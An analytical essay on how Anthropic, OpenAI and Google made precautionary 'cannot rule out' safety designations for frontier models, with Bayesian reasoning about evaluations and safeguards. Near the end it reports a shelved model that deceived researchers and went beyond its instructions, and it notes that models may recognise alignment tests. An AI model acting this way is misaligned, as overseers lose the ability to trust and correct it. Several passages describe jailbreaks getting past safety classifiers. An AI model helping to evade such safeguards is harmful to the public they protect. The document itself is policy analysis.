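The new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), although the threshold also covers chemical, nuclear and radiological ones. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts from a test of plainly harmful requests, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer the model had given without them.

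Anthropic had already paid outsiders for universal jailbreaks of the classifiers in a trial on Sonnet 3.7. This and other red-teaming turned up a few potentially effective ones, and Anthropic said it had found remedies for them. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the filters for legitimate scientific work. Security and related jobs made up 5.2% of Anthropic's workforce, at the low end of the 5–10% that its policy had anticipated.

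### Was ASL-3 a duty or a choice?

Anthropic explained the activation in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In its announcement, it wrote that it is "required" to apply higher safeguards if it has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. A paragraph later, it wrote that the policy "allows" it to use "a higher standard than we are sure is needed". The policy has the same ambiguity. In the main text, Anthropic committed to upgrading its safeguards whenever it cannot show that a model is far enough below the threshold, but footnote 9 describes the safeguards as something the company would "choose to implement".

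Some of the tension comes from the word "needed". A safeguard may be needed because the model is dangerous or because the policy requires it. Anthropic was unsure about the danger, but the policy clearly required the safeguards once the company had failed to make the showing needed for ASL-2. If this reading is right, "precautionary" describes the state of the evidence and does not mean that Anthropic was free to do otherwise. Releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2 would have broken the policy. Returning to ASL-2 would also require a successful showing, not just a change of mind by the company.

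The timing suggests that the ASL-3 designation for Opus 4 was more of a choice. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its "next, most advanced model", even if it had not determined that the model needed them, partly to gain practice. If Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 because of this plan, the designation provides little information about the model, and it also sets a weak precedent, because a company that volunteers safeguards for one model can decline to do so for another.

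Anthropic's testing priorities also fit this reading. Anthropic says its rule-out tests focused on excluding ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It did not list excluding ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a focus. If Anthropic already planned to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4, it would have had little reason to spend scarce expert time trying to prove the safeguards unnecessary. "Unable to rule out" may therefore partly reflect how hard Anthropic tried, though the policy requires the upgrade either way.

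Both accounts are probably true. Anthropic chose early to apply the safeguards, and its later failure to rule out the threshold made them mandatory. The Opus 4 case therefore cannot show whether the rule would have constrained a reluctant company. That would take a case in which Anthropic could not rule out a threshold and had not already planned to apply the safeguards. Sonnet 4 fell outside the early plan, which covered only the most advanced model, but it doesn't provide such a case because Anthropic judged that it had ruled out the threshold for that model.

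### ChatGPT agent and the line after o3

OpenAI had no equivalent duty at the High level, so its first precautionary designation, for ChatGPT agent, was more clearly a choice. The product, released on 17 July 2025, combined a tool for writing long research reports with one that operates a web browser, and could also run code. The most useful comparison is o3, which OpenAI released in April and placed below High in biology.

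The automated tests in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) showed little difference between the agent and earlier models. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent scored no higher than earlier models, and even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than any earlier model but remained below the median PhD scientist's score of 42%. On questions about tacit knowledge, which people normally learn through lab work, every model tested beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none beat the 80% scored by the experts' consensus answers. OpenAI compared these results with human baselines but did not give a score that would count as High.

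Outside testers found larger differences. Staff from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, judged the agent to be about as good as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required finding and combining several sources. On ten very hard biology questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any model compared with it. Even without that bias, a model with o3's 15% success rate on each question would get four or more right by luck about 5% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not strong evidence that the agent is better.

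SecureBio's tests also had an elicitation problem. Partway through, the agent apparently began answering after a single short burst of reasoning, without its usual chain of searches. Its scores on two question sets then dropped below o3's, but those low scores are poor evidence that the agent lacked the knowledge.

Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. They rated it close to a specialist on knowledge questions and weaker on tasks that required tools. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes for graduate students with laboratory experience. But its mistakes could set back a semi-experienced user by months and cost thousands of dollars, and a beginner would need practical skills that it could not supply.

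OpenAI concluded that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High because of the trend across models. Earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and OpenAI believed that improvements that might each look minor could together carry a model over the threshold.

There is good reason for this, since a developer that compares each model only with the last one it cleared can approve many small increases in capability without noticing that they add up to a large one. Anthropic had the same worry about its creative biology test, calling the problem a "frog-boiling effect".

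But the argument doesn't explain why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High and not o3. If o3 was on the cusp of High in April, OpenAI could hardly have ruled out that it had already reached it. Under Anthropic's rule, being that close would probably have been enough to require safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, the test was whether o3 had reached High, and a model on the cusp has not. The two companies could therefore have made different decisions from the same evidence about o3 without either breaking its own policy.

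OpenAI also had safeguards ready by July, after more than a year of work on biological risks. It trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable answers on research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier checked every conversation for biology, and a slower reasoning model examined those it passed on. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material, but about 35% of what it flagged was not dangerous. OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to catch more dangerous material. It also banned accounts, offered rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, and began building a programme to give vetted researchers fuller answers.

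### GPT-5.3-Codex and the three cyber tests

In February 2026, OpenAI applied the rule to cybersecurity for the first time, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had found that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did not reach the High threshold, but expected models to cross it soon.

This time, OpenAI had clearer marks. It had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. As OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes, the company assigned one test to each skill:

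- **Professional capture-the-flag challenges**, in which the model breaks into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. These follow fixed attack paths.
- **CVE-Bench**, in which it finds and exploits real flaws in web applications. OpenAI used this to measure consistency, but it covers only one type of software.
- **Cyber Range**, in which it carries out a whole operation in a simulated network. The network has no active defenders and fewer distractions than a real one.

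Because of these limitations, OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. Failing any one therefore rules out High, which makes the logic clearer than in the biology decision, but the set has no harder test to show whether a model that passes all three has reached High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model had reached High.

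In the earlier Bayesian example, passing one rule-out test raised the estimated probability that the model had reached High from 10% to 17%. Passing three independent tests with the same pass rates would raise it to about 43%. If the tests measured much the same skill, so that a model that passed one always passed the others, the estimate would stay at 17%. With these numbers, a model that passed all three tests would still more likely than not be below High.

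GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for the earlier model. OpenAI ran each of the 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times, so the gap is about three successful runs out of 102 and could easily be chance. The change in designation must therefore depend on Cyber Range, or on a small difference that happened to cross a threshold. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency.

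Some accounts of the decision were less cautious. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that this was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". His post stated that the model had reached the threshold, a finding OpenAI had expressly declined to make. Fortune presented the post as a statement of what OpenAI believed the model could do, though the same article quoted the company's blog post about lacking definitive evidence.

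The safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring, and enforcement guided by intelligence about known attackers. OpenAI reserved some advanced capabilities for trusted users because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google made its first biological designation, for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, on 1 August 2025, between OpenAI's two. The model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, and it differed enough from earlier Gemini models that Google ran a full set of evaluations. The designation concerned CBRN uplift level 1, which at the time covered models that could significantly assist a poorly resourced attacker and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties.

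Deep Think beat the best previous Gemini model on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry. Google considers such knowledge necessary but not sufficient for serious harm. Experts also graded longer answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, which they found often more detailed and sometimes more accurate than before. But the answers did not consistently get an attacker past all the main obstacles.

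Expert red-teaming mattered more to Google's decision. Google had eight internal and seven external specialists work through attack scenarios from the position of someone with few resources, then estimate how much the model would increase the chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists this assessment and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons Google decided the model had reached the alert threshold.

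These were opinions about uplift, whereas Anthropic had measured it, though only for written plans. Google also had only interim results from its independent testers. The testers found some increase in capability, but also mistakes that a user would need expert knowledge to notice. Such mistakes would seriously hinder the unskilled attacker whom the threshold describes.

Google concluded that it needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. It wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had, so it took "a precautionary approach". It added filters, rate limits, monitoring with human review of suspicious conversations, and the power to disable accounts. Its security already met the framework's standard for this level, so the designation brought no new protection for the weights. Before the launch, an internal council reviewed the argument that these measures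 were adequate.

Deep Think also exceeded Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it, but Google said Deep Think had not reached the critical level. Google could rule this out because it had tests hard enough for the model to fail. Deep Think solved all 13 of Google's medium-difficulty hacking challenges but only 3 of 13 hard ones, and only 4 of 12 hard tasks in a second set. Google considered the hard challenges the most representative of real attacks. It had no comparable biological test, so its conclusion on the biological alert was "more evaluation needed".

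### Do the wordings make the same claim?

All three developers said they had not shown that their models were over the threshold, but they differed in what else they claimed. "No definitive evidence" means only that the probability of a model being over the threshold is not close to 100%, so a developer could honestly say it even at 1%. "Cannot rule out" means that this probability is not close to zero, though it could be as high as 99%. OpenAI used only "no definitive evidence" for ChatGPT agent, although its remarks about cumulative progress imply "cannot rule out" as well. It used both phrases for GPT-5.3-Codex.

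| Model | Key wording | Did the developer say it could not exclude the threshold? | Did its framework require safeguards on that ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent | "do not have definitive evidence" | Only by implication | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | "cannot rule out" | Yes | Not automatically |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | "do not have definitive evidence" and "cannot rule out" | Yes | No |

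## Why test results stop deciding the safeguard level

Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, and Anthropic released it under ASL-3. The safeguards would have been the same if it had scored 95%, and probably also if it had scored 60%, because Anthropic already couldn't rule out CBRN-3 after the uplift trial and the input from outside experts. Once Anthropic can't rule out a threshold, higher scores don't change the safeguard level unless they make it hard to rule out the next threshold too.

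In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold if it already has the safeguards that threshold calls for. It explained that the question is then "less load-bearing for our overall assessment of risk".

The danger still depends on *p*, the probability that the model is over the threshold. With the earlier figures (a loss of 1,000 and safeguards that prevent 80% of it), the expected loss with safeguards is 60 at *p* = 30% and 180 at *p* = 90%. Raising the 80% to 90% with a better filter would save 30 in the first case and 90 in the second, so a developer might sensibly pay 50 for the filter only in the second. A framework with a few fixed levels doesn't require that adjustment, though a developer can still make it. In June 2026 Anthropic widened the filter on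 a new model, Claude Fable 5, from a narrow set of weapons-related requests to most requests about biology and chemistry. It cited models' growing ability to do real scientific work and the danger from well-resourced attackers, the group that the upper weapons threshold is concerned with.

### How many low scores it takes to restore exclusion

Low scores have surprisingly little power to bring a model back down a level. Suppose testers put *p* at 30% and run one more test. Because elicitation is weak, a model over the threshold fails this test 60% of the time, while a model below it fails 95% of the time. If the model fails, the new estimate is

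0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.845, or about 21%.

In the earlier example, safeguards stopped being worthwhile when *p* fell to 1.25%, so 21% is still far too high to drop them. Each further failure multiplies the odds by the same factor, 0.6 / 0.95, or about 0.63. After seven failures in a row, *p* is still 1.7%, and the eighth lowers it to 1.1%, below the threshold.

A harmless model may not fail all eight tests. It passes each one 5% of the time by luck, so it has about a one in three chance of passing at least one. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by eight (0.4 / 0.05), and it takes between four and five further failures to undo that.

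The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which real tests rarely are. The same team often runs them on the same snapshots of the model with the same tools, so a single mistake can lower every score. This happened to ChatGPT agent, whose scores on two of SecureBio's question sets fell after it stopped running its usual chain of searches. Late in its testing of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

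Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared mistake has broken the whole test setup, so that any model fails every test. If the setup works, a model over the threshold fails each test 20% of the time and a model below it fails 90% of the time. The overall failure rates on any single test are still 60% and 95%, but a run of failures is now much weaker evidence that the model is below the threshold.

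| Failures in a row | *p* if the tests are independent | *p* if one flaw may affect them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 15% | 20% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 6 | 2.6% | 22% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 23% |

If the tests may share a flaw, the estimate *p* never falls below about 20%, and it starts to rise again after the second failure. A long run of failures makes it more likely that the setup is broken, and failures in a broken setup give no information about the model. Repairing the setup would help far more than adding tests. If the testers knew that the setup worked, three failures would bring *p* down to about 0.5%.

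### When another test is worth running

A test has value for the safeguard decision only if one of its possible results would change that decision. At *p* = 30%, the single test above gives an estimate of 77% after a pass and 21% after a fail. Both estimates are high enough to require safeguards, so the test has no value for this decision.

If a model already has safeguards, one failure on this test justifies removing them only if *p* was below about 2% before the test. If a model has no safeguards, one pass justifies adding them if *p* was above about 0.16%. The test can therefore justify adding safeguards much more easily than removing them.

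With these numbers, a series of tests has some value, but very little. The model fails all eight independent tests with a probability of about 47%. The developer could then drop the safeguards and save their cost of 10, but it would accept an expected loss of about 8.6 from the remaining 1.1% chance that the model is dangerous. The net gain in that case is 1.4, so planning the series is worth about 0.7 on average. Even a perfect test would be worth only 7, because it would have a 70% chance of clearing the model and saving the 10. A developer that had to pay for expert graders and weeks of staff time could reasonably decide not to run the tests.

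Testing becomes more valuable as the safeguards become more burdensome. If keeping a designation costs money on every later model, or turns away thousands of biologists, a good test could be worth a large investment. Testing a model after it has been designated can also show which kinds of request are most important to filter out, and the results may be relevant to the next threshold.

### What the case for the safeguards rests on

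Once further capability testing can't change the safeguard level, the release depends on whether the safeguards work. Anthropic made the case for Claude Opus 4's safeguards in a separate document, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), and published a redacted version.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires protection that is "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic considered a numerical target infeasible because nobody has real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks. It instead interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely routes to a weapon and place significant obstacles along them. It rejected stricter readings, such as guarding against every route or stopping every attempt, as out of proportion to the benefit. Anthropic therefore judged its safeguards against its own interpretation of the standard and did not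 estimate *r*, the share of the loss that they prevent.

Anthropic's argument depends on its expectation that an unskilled attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which a single lucky bypass would not supply. On that view, the main danger is a universal jailbreak that still produces detailed, accurate answers. Anthropic admitted it was uncertain about this. Someone might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone, and the company had less assurance against that kind of attack.

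The best-known evidence came from a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got through all eight. Each of those four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. A grader also told them how good their answers were, which a real attacker would not have, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of this feedback.

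However, Anthropic had run the challenge on earlier classifiers. The ones it deployed were smaller, were meant to raise fewer false alarms, and initially covered biology instead of chemistry. Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust. The evidence that jailbroken answers are worse than unrestricted ones is also mixed. Jailbroken answers scored lower on seven of the eight questions and slightly higher on the other. Part of the gap probably arose because people moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

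Automated tests of the release version filled some of the gap. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, which rewarded outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. A system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack blocked 93.1% of the same set. These results are encouraging, but tests on known attacks can't show how the classifiers would handle a new one.

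Anthropic therefore also tested how quickly it could respond to reported jailbreaks. Retraining a classifier on variations of them cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deployment could take days. Retraining also raised the false-alarm rate on one set of biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

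The experiment closest to measuring *r* was an uplift trial of the safeguards. Anthropic asked 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it tested only one jailbreak.

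On this basis, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. An attacker working for a month could still expect three to six such days, so the safeguards would help mainly by interrupting access and making the answers worse. Later events can show whether the prediction was wrong.

### What outsiders can check

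The results table for Claude Opus 4 contains the scores and many of Anthropic's thresholds, so a reader can judge whether it was plausible that Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3. The reader can also question the decision to clear Claude Sonnet 4.

The reader can't work out the probability Anthropic had in mind, the weight it gave each test, or the results it kept private. Above all, the table contains no evidence about whether the safeguards work. A reader who knew only that a developer couldn't rule out that its model had reached a threshold couldn't tell whether the developer should release the model widely, release it to a few customers, or hold it back.

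In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, with filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of vetted partners. Both forms had the same underlying capabilities, so capability results can't explain why Anthropic released only one of them to the public.

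Critics have grounds to complain that a "cannot rule out" decision can't be falsified. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer was right to be careful, and if nothing happens, the developer can credit the safeguards or point out that it never called the model dangerous. More test results won't show whether the decision was right, because almost any score is compatible with it.

A defender can answer that outsiders should check whether the safeguards work. Anyone with an account can attack a public filter, and a working jailbreak is a concrete result that others can repeat. The launch of Fable 5 tested this argument. Anthropic released the model on the grounds that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". An external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in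 a brief test. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals, reportedly after warnings that Amazon researchers had bypassed the cyber safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all customers and later restored it.

Neither side in that dispute needed a new capability test. They disagreed about how good the safeguards had to be, which the ASL-3 report had also left to Anthropic's judgment. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out that Anthropic had itself judged the version without safeguards too risky for the public, so an easy way around the safeguards would bring back the same danger. Anthropic replied that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer and that Fable's safeguards were more effective than any deployed before.

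The defence works for public filters but has gaps. Outsiders can't safely test the security of the weights by trying to steal them. Anthropic also kept the details of its weapons threat models internal, so an outsider who finds a jailbreak may not know whether it exposes anything that matters. The company promised that its Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate any meaningful change in the evidence and take corrective action within 30 days, but it called its list of possible responses examples, not commitments.

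Attacking safeguards can show that they are too weak, but not that they are unnecessary. If Fable 5 passes a biologist's harmless questions to a less capable model, the biologist can reasonably complain, and proving that the filter works doesn't address that complaint. Attacks also can't check whether a model such as Sonnet 4 was rightly cleared, because it doesn't have the safeguards in question. Both cases depend on how capable the model is, which is where the evidence is weakest.

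### Three decisions reached by other routes

Test results still matter, since specific results drove two of the three main decisions to hold models back in 2026.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April because of what the model had done in cybersecurity tests on real software. With little human guidance, it found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and built working attacks on them. A standard benchmark such as Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, would not have shown how large the change was. The model solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic used in all ten attempts, and the company considered the test too saturated to be informative.

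Anthropic did not need to say "cannot rule out", because the model had demonstrated the ability. It also lacked safeguards it trusted for a public release, so it gave the model to selected partners under terms that limited its use to defensive security work. The strength of the capability evidence matters again when adequate safeguards are missing, as the break-even argument implies.

But Anthropic stated that withholding the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, which is its safety framework, the company had assessed catastrophic risks as low. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, called the policy's failure to identify the danger alarming. He was reassured that Anthropic had held the model back anyway, but concluded that such decisions are "all a matter of trust". That seems right about the decision to withhold.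 Outsiders could examine the flaws the model had found once Anthropic disclosed them, but they had no rule for predicting how the company would respond to them.

Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, which it described as belonging to the same class of capability. The scores had not fallen. Anthropic had kept the first model from the public because of its capability results, and it gave improved safeguards as the reason for releasing Fable 5.

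OpenAI based its September decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on a different kind of test. It had planned to release the model in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

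These were alignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to misuse it. A bad result on such a test is easier to act on than a low score on a biology test, because the low score may only reflect weak elicitation, while deception that testers have already seen is hard to explain that way. Misuse filters are a poor remedy for this behavior because they screen for dangerous requests, and the requests here may be ordinary.

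Good behaviour in an alignment test is much weaker evidence, because a model may recognise the test. This matters for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on deception tests, so outsiders can at least see part of the case for releasing that model. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" implies a standard for GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't tell from it how far the model fell short.

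Anthropic's decision in November depended least on any model's results. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed a delay in the company's model training in an essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He gave general reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): progress is getting faster, and AI is surpassing human abilities in one field after another. He also wrote that whether an AI system can be misused for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards "and how they test them".

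The delay did not reverse Anthropic's earlier position. In August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and argued for a slower pace instead. Outsiders cannot test a training delay the way they can test a public filter by attacking it.

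## Whether later models inherit the designation

Between August 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic released at least 18 more Claude models, counting the Fable and Mythos versions of the same weights separately. All but one received Claude Opus 4's designation or its 2026 equivalent.

A developer might carry a designation over because the new model performs similarly to one it has already designated, or because its policy commits it to keeping the safeguards. The safeguards might also already cover the whole product, so that exempting one model would take a separate decision. These reasons often appear in the same system card, but poor scores for the new model can undermine only the first.

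### Comparison with a designated model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* places it under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure", as with Opus 4, and refers readers to the earlier card for the reasons. Opus 4.1 met neither condition for being "notably more capable", so Anthropic's policy required no new tests. The company ran automated tests anyway to track progress and check its assumptions. Mowshowitz approved of this approach in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, on the grounds that a developer can't do a full round of testing for every small update.

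Inferring Opus 4.1's designation from Opus 4's is sound. If the newer model can do everything relevant that the older one can, it is over the threshold in every case where the older one is. A 30% chance that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3 would then mean at least a 30% chance for Opus 4.1. Anthropic doesn't need to know the actual probability for Opus 4 to conclude that the probability for Opus 4.1 is at least as high.

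Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was a harder case because Anthropic had two models to compare it with. Its direct predecessor, Sonnet 4, had ASL-2 safeguards, and Opus 4.1 had ASL-3. The policy excused a model below the "notably more capable" standard from further testing, but that exemption doesn't determine which safeguards the model should have. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with both lines, found that it scored higher than Opus 4.1 on many tests, and concluded that it needed the same protection. Sonnet 4.5 therefore took its designation from the Opus line, even though Sonnet 4 had been cleared for ASL-2 four months earlier.

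That seems right on the evidence, though the evidence was thinner than in May. Anthropic relied on automated tests for Sonnet 4.5 and compared the results with those of Opus 4.1, which had not had a full assessment either and had inherited its designation from Opus 4. The human uplift trial that had made Anthropic hesitate about Opus 4 therefore bore on Sonnet 4.5 only indirectly, through Opus 4.1.

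Anthropic described the decision in two ways, much as it had for Opus 4. It wrote that the model's performance "requires deployment under ASL-3 protections", and a few lines later that it "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and was taking "a precautionary, provisional action". The word "provisional" suggests a later review, but Anthropic's account of the decision gives neither a date nor a test for one. Anthropic had also prepared for an ASL-3 release because of the capabilities it expected the model to have.

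In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards, the same standard as Claude Opus 4.6, after finding that it performed at or below Opus 4.6's level. This is a good argument that Sonnet 4.6 didn't need stronger safeguards than Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 needed equally strong ones. If Opus 4.6 had a 30% chance of being over the threshold, a weaker model could have any chance from zero to 30%.

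Sonnet 4.6 was a large general improvement on Sonnet 4.5, which already had ASL-3, but Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 scored below previously released models on all its CBRN evaluations. Its gains in coding and office work are therefore weak evidence about its ability to help with weapons, and a weak reason to carry over Sonnet 4.5's designation.

In Anthropic's defense, I think the burden of proof justified the safeguards. Under the 2025 policy, the company had to make a positive case for releasing a model under ASL-2, and it didn't try to make one for Sonnet 4.6. It needed the comparison with Opus 4.6 only to rule out the level above those safeguards.

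### The exception: Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, only weeks after Sonnet 4.5. Its two most recent models at the time both had ASL-3 safeguards, but because Haiku was "a smaller class of model", Anthropic tested whether it could rule out the need for ASL-3. It judged that it could, and released the model under ASL-2.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) |
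|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 76% | 60% |
| Long virology task 2 | 17% | 58% |
| Virology questions with images | 32% | 36% |
| Laboratory protocols (LAB-Bench) | 69% | 74% |
| DNA and protein sequences (LAB-Bench) | 66% | 68% |
| Cloning scenarios (LAB-Bench) | 45% | 49% |
| Reading figures (LAB-Bench) | 49% | 40% |
| Hard software problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |

Haiku and Sonnet 4 were comparable at evading DNA-order screening. Both fully met three of the five criteria, and Haiku did better on a fourth. On the fifth, where no model had come close to full marks, Haiku scored 50%, slightly above the much larger Sonnet 4.5. Haiku scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on every test aimed at ASL-4.

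Anthropic's conclusion that Haiku 4.5 "remained well below ASL-3 thresholds across all domains of concern" is a generous summary of these results. Haiku scored 76% on the first virology task, just under Anthropic's upper threshold of 80% and far above the 50% threshold for ruling out ASL-3. It also beat the expert average on the questions with images, as nearly every recent model did.

The case for clearing Haiku depends heavily on the second virology task. Anthropic said the model couldn't reliably design sequences, since it scored 87% on that part of the first task but only 19% on that part of the second. This is plausible, but a fault in the test setup might also produce such a low score on one half of one task. Anthropic reduced that risk by testing several snapshots, including versions without safety training, and reporting results for the one that scored highest on most tests.

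In May, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks. In October the figures were 60% and 58%. A shift of about five points in the same model suggests that small gaps between models mean little, but the gap between 17% and 58% is far too large to be noise.

Anthropic ran no uplift trial or expert red-teaming on Haiku 4.5 and didn't ask its government partners to test the model before release. Automated tests were enough to clear this small model, five months after Anthropic had used human trials and outside experts to help clear Sonnet 4. Anthropic cleared Haiku 4.5 largely because it resembled Sonnet 4, which it had cleared largely because it resembled Sonnet 3.7. Clearances can be inherited as easily as designations, and an error in an inherited clearance is more dangerous because the later model has no ASL-3 safeguards.

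### Why the size of the model mattered

Small models usually know less and reason less well than large ones trained at about the same time, so the testers could reasonably start from a lower probability that a small model has dangerous biological capabilities. Size is only indirect evidence of those capabilities.

This makes a large difference. In the earlier example, testers who started at 30% needed eight independent failures on a weak test before the probability fell below the break-even point of 1.25%. If they start at 3% instead, because the model is small, one failure on the same test lowers the probability to 1.9% and a second lowers it to 1.2%, so they can stop after two.

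So the decision depended heavily on the starting assumption, and Anthropic didn't publish a number for it or explain how much weight it gave to model size. Anthropic may also have had a practical motive that it didn't state. A filter that adds a fixed amount of computing to each answer is a bigger burden on a cheap, fast model than on an expensive one, so ruling out ASL-3 would have been more worth the effort for Haiku than for Sonnet 4.5.

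By October 2026, the assumption about small models had changed. Anthropic (2026) states in its online model summaries that it treats Claude Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1, the 2026 threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It again used only automated tests because the model was not at the frontier. On four tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about as high as Claude Sonnet 5 or higher, but lower than Claude Opus 5.

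Anthropic assessed Haiku 5.5 much as it had assessed Haiku 4.5, by comparing it with another model. Haiku 4.5 had resembled Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had cleared, while Haiku 5.5 resembled Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had designated. The decision on Haiku 5.5 wasn't arbitrary, because Sonnet 5 did considerably better than Sonnet 4 on the biology tests, and a small model that matches Sonnet 5 deserves the same caution.

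### The promise to keep the ASL-3 protections

A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, a week after the release of Sonnet 4.6. In it, Anthropic promised to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" for models at the CB-1 level. The classifiers must be at least as robust as the company's first ones, and Anthropic may change other details as long as the result is equally or more robust.

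Previously, a new Claude model kept ASL-3 because Anthropic hadn't shown that the model could do without it. The new promise is about the safeguards themselves, and weak test scores don't release Anthropic from it. But Anthropic tied the promise to a level of capability, so someone still has to decide whether a given model belongs at that level. The promise doesn't cover models that Anthropic places below CB-1, which would presumably include something like Haiku 4.5.

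When Anthropic describes its safeguards in a Risk Report, it commits either to follow that description or to track and report noteworthy departures, usually in a later Risk Report. The policy therefore permits departures that the company reports.

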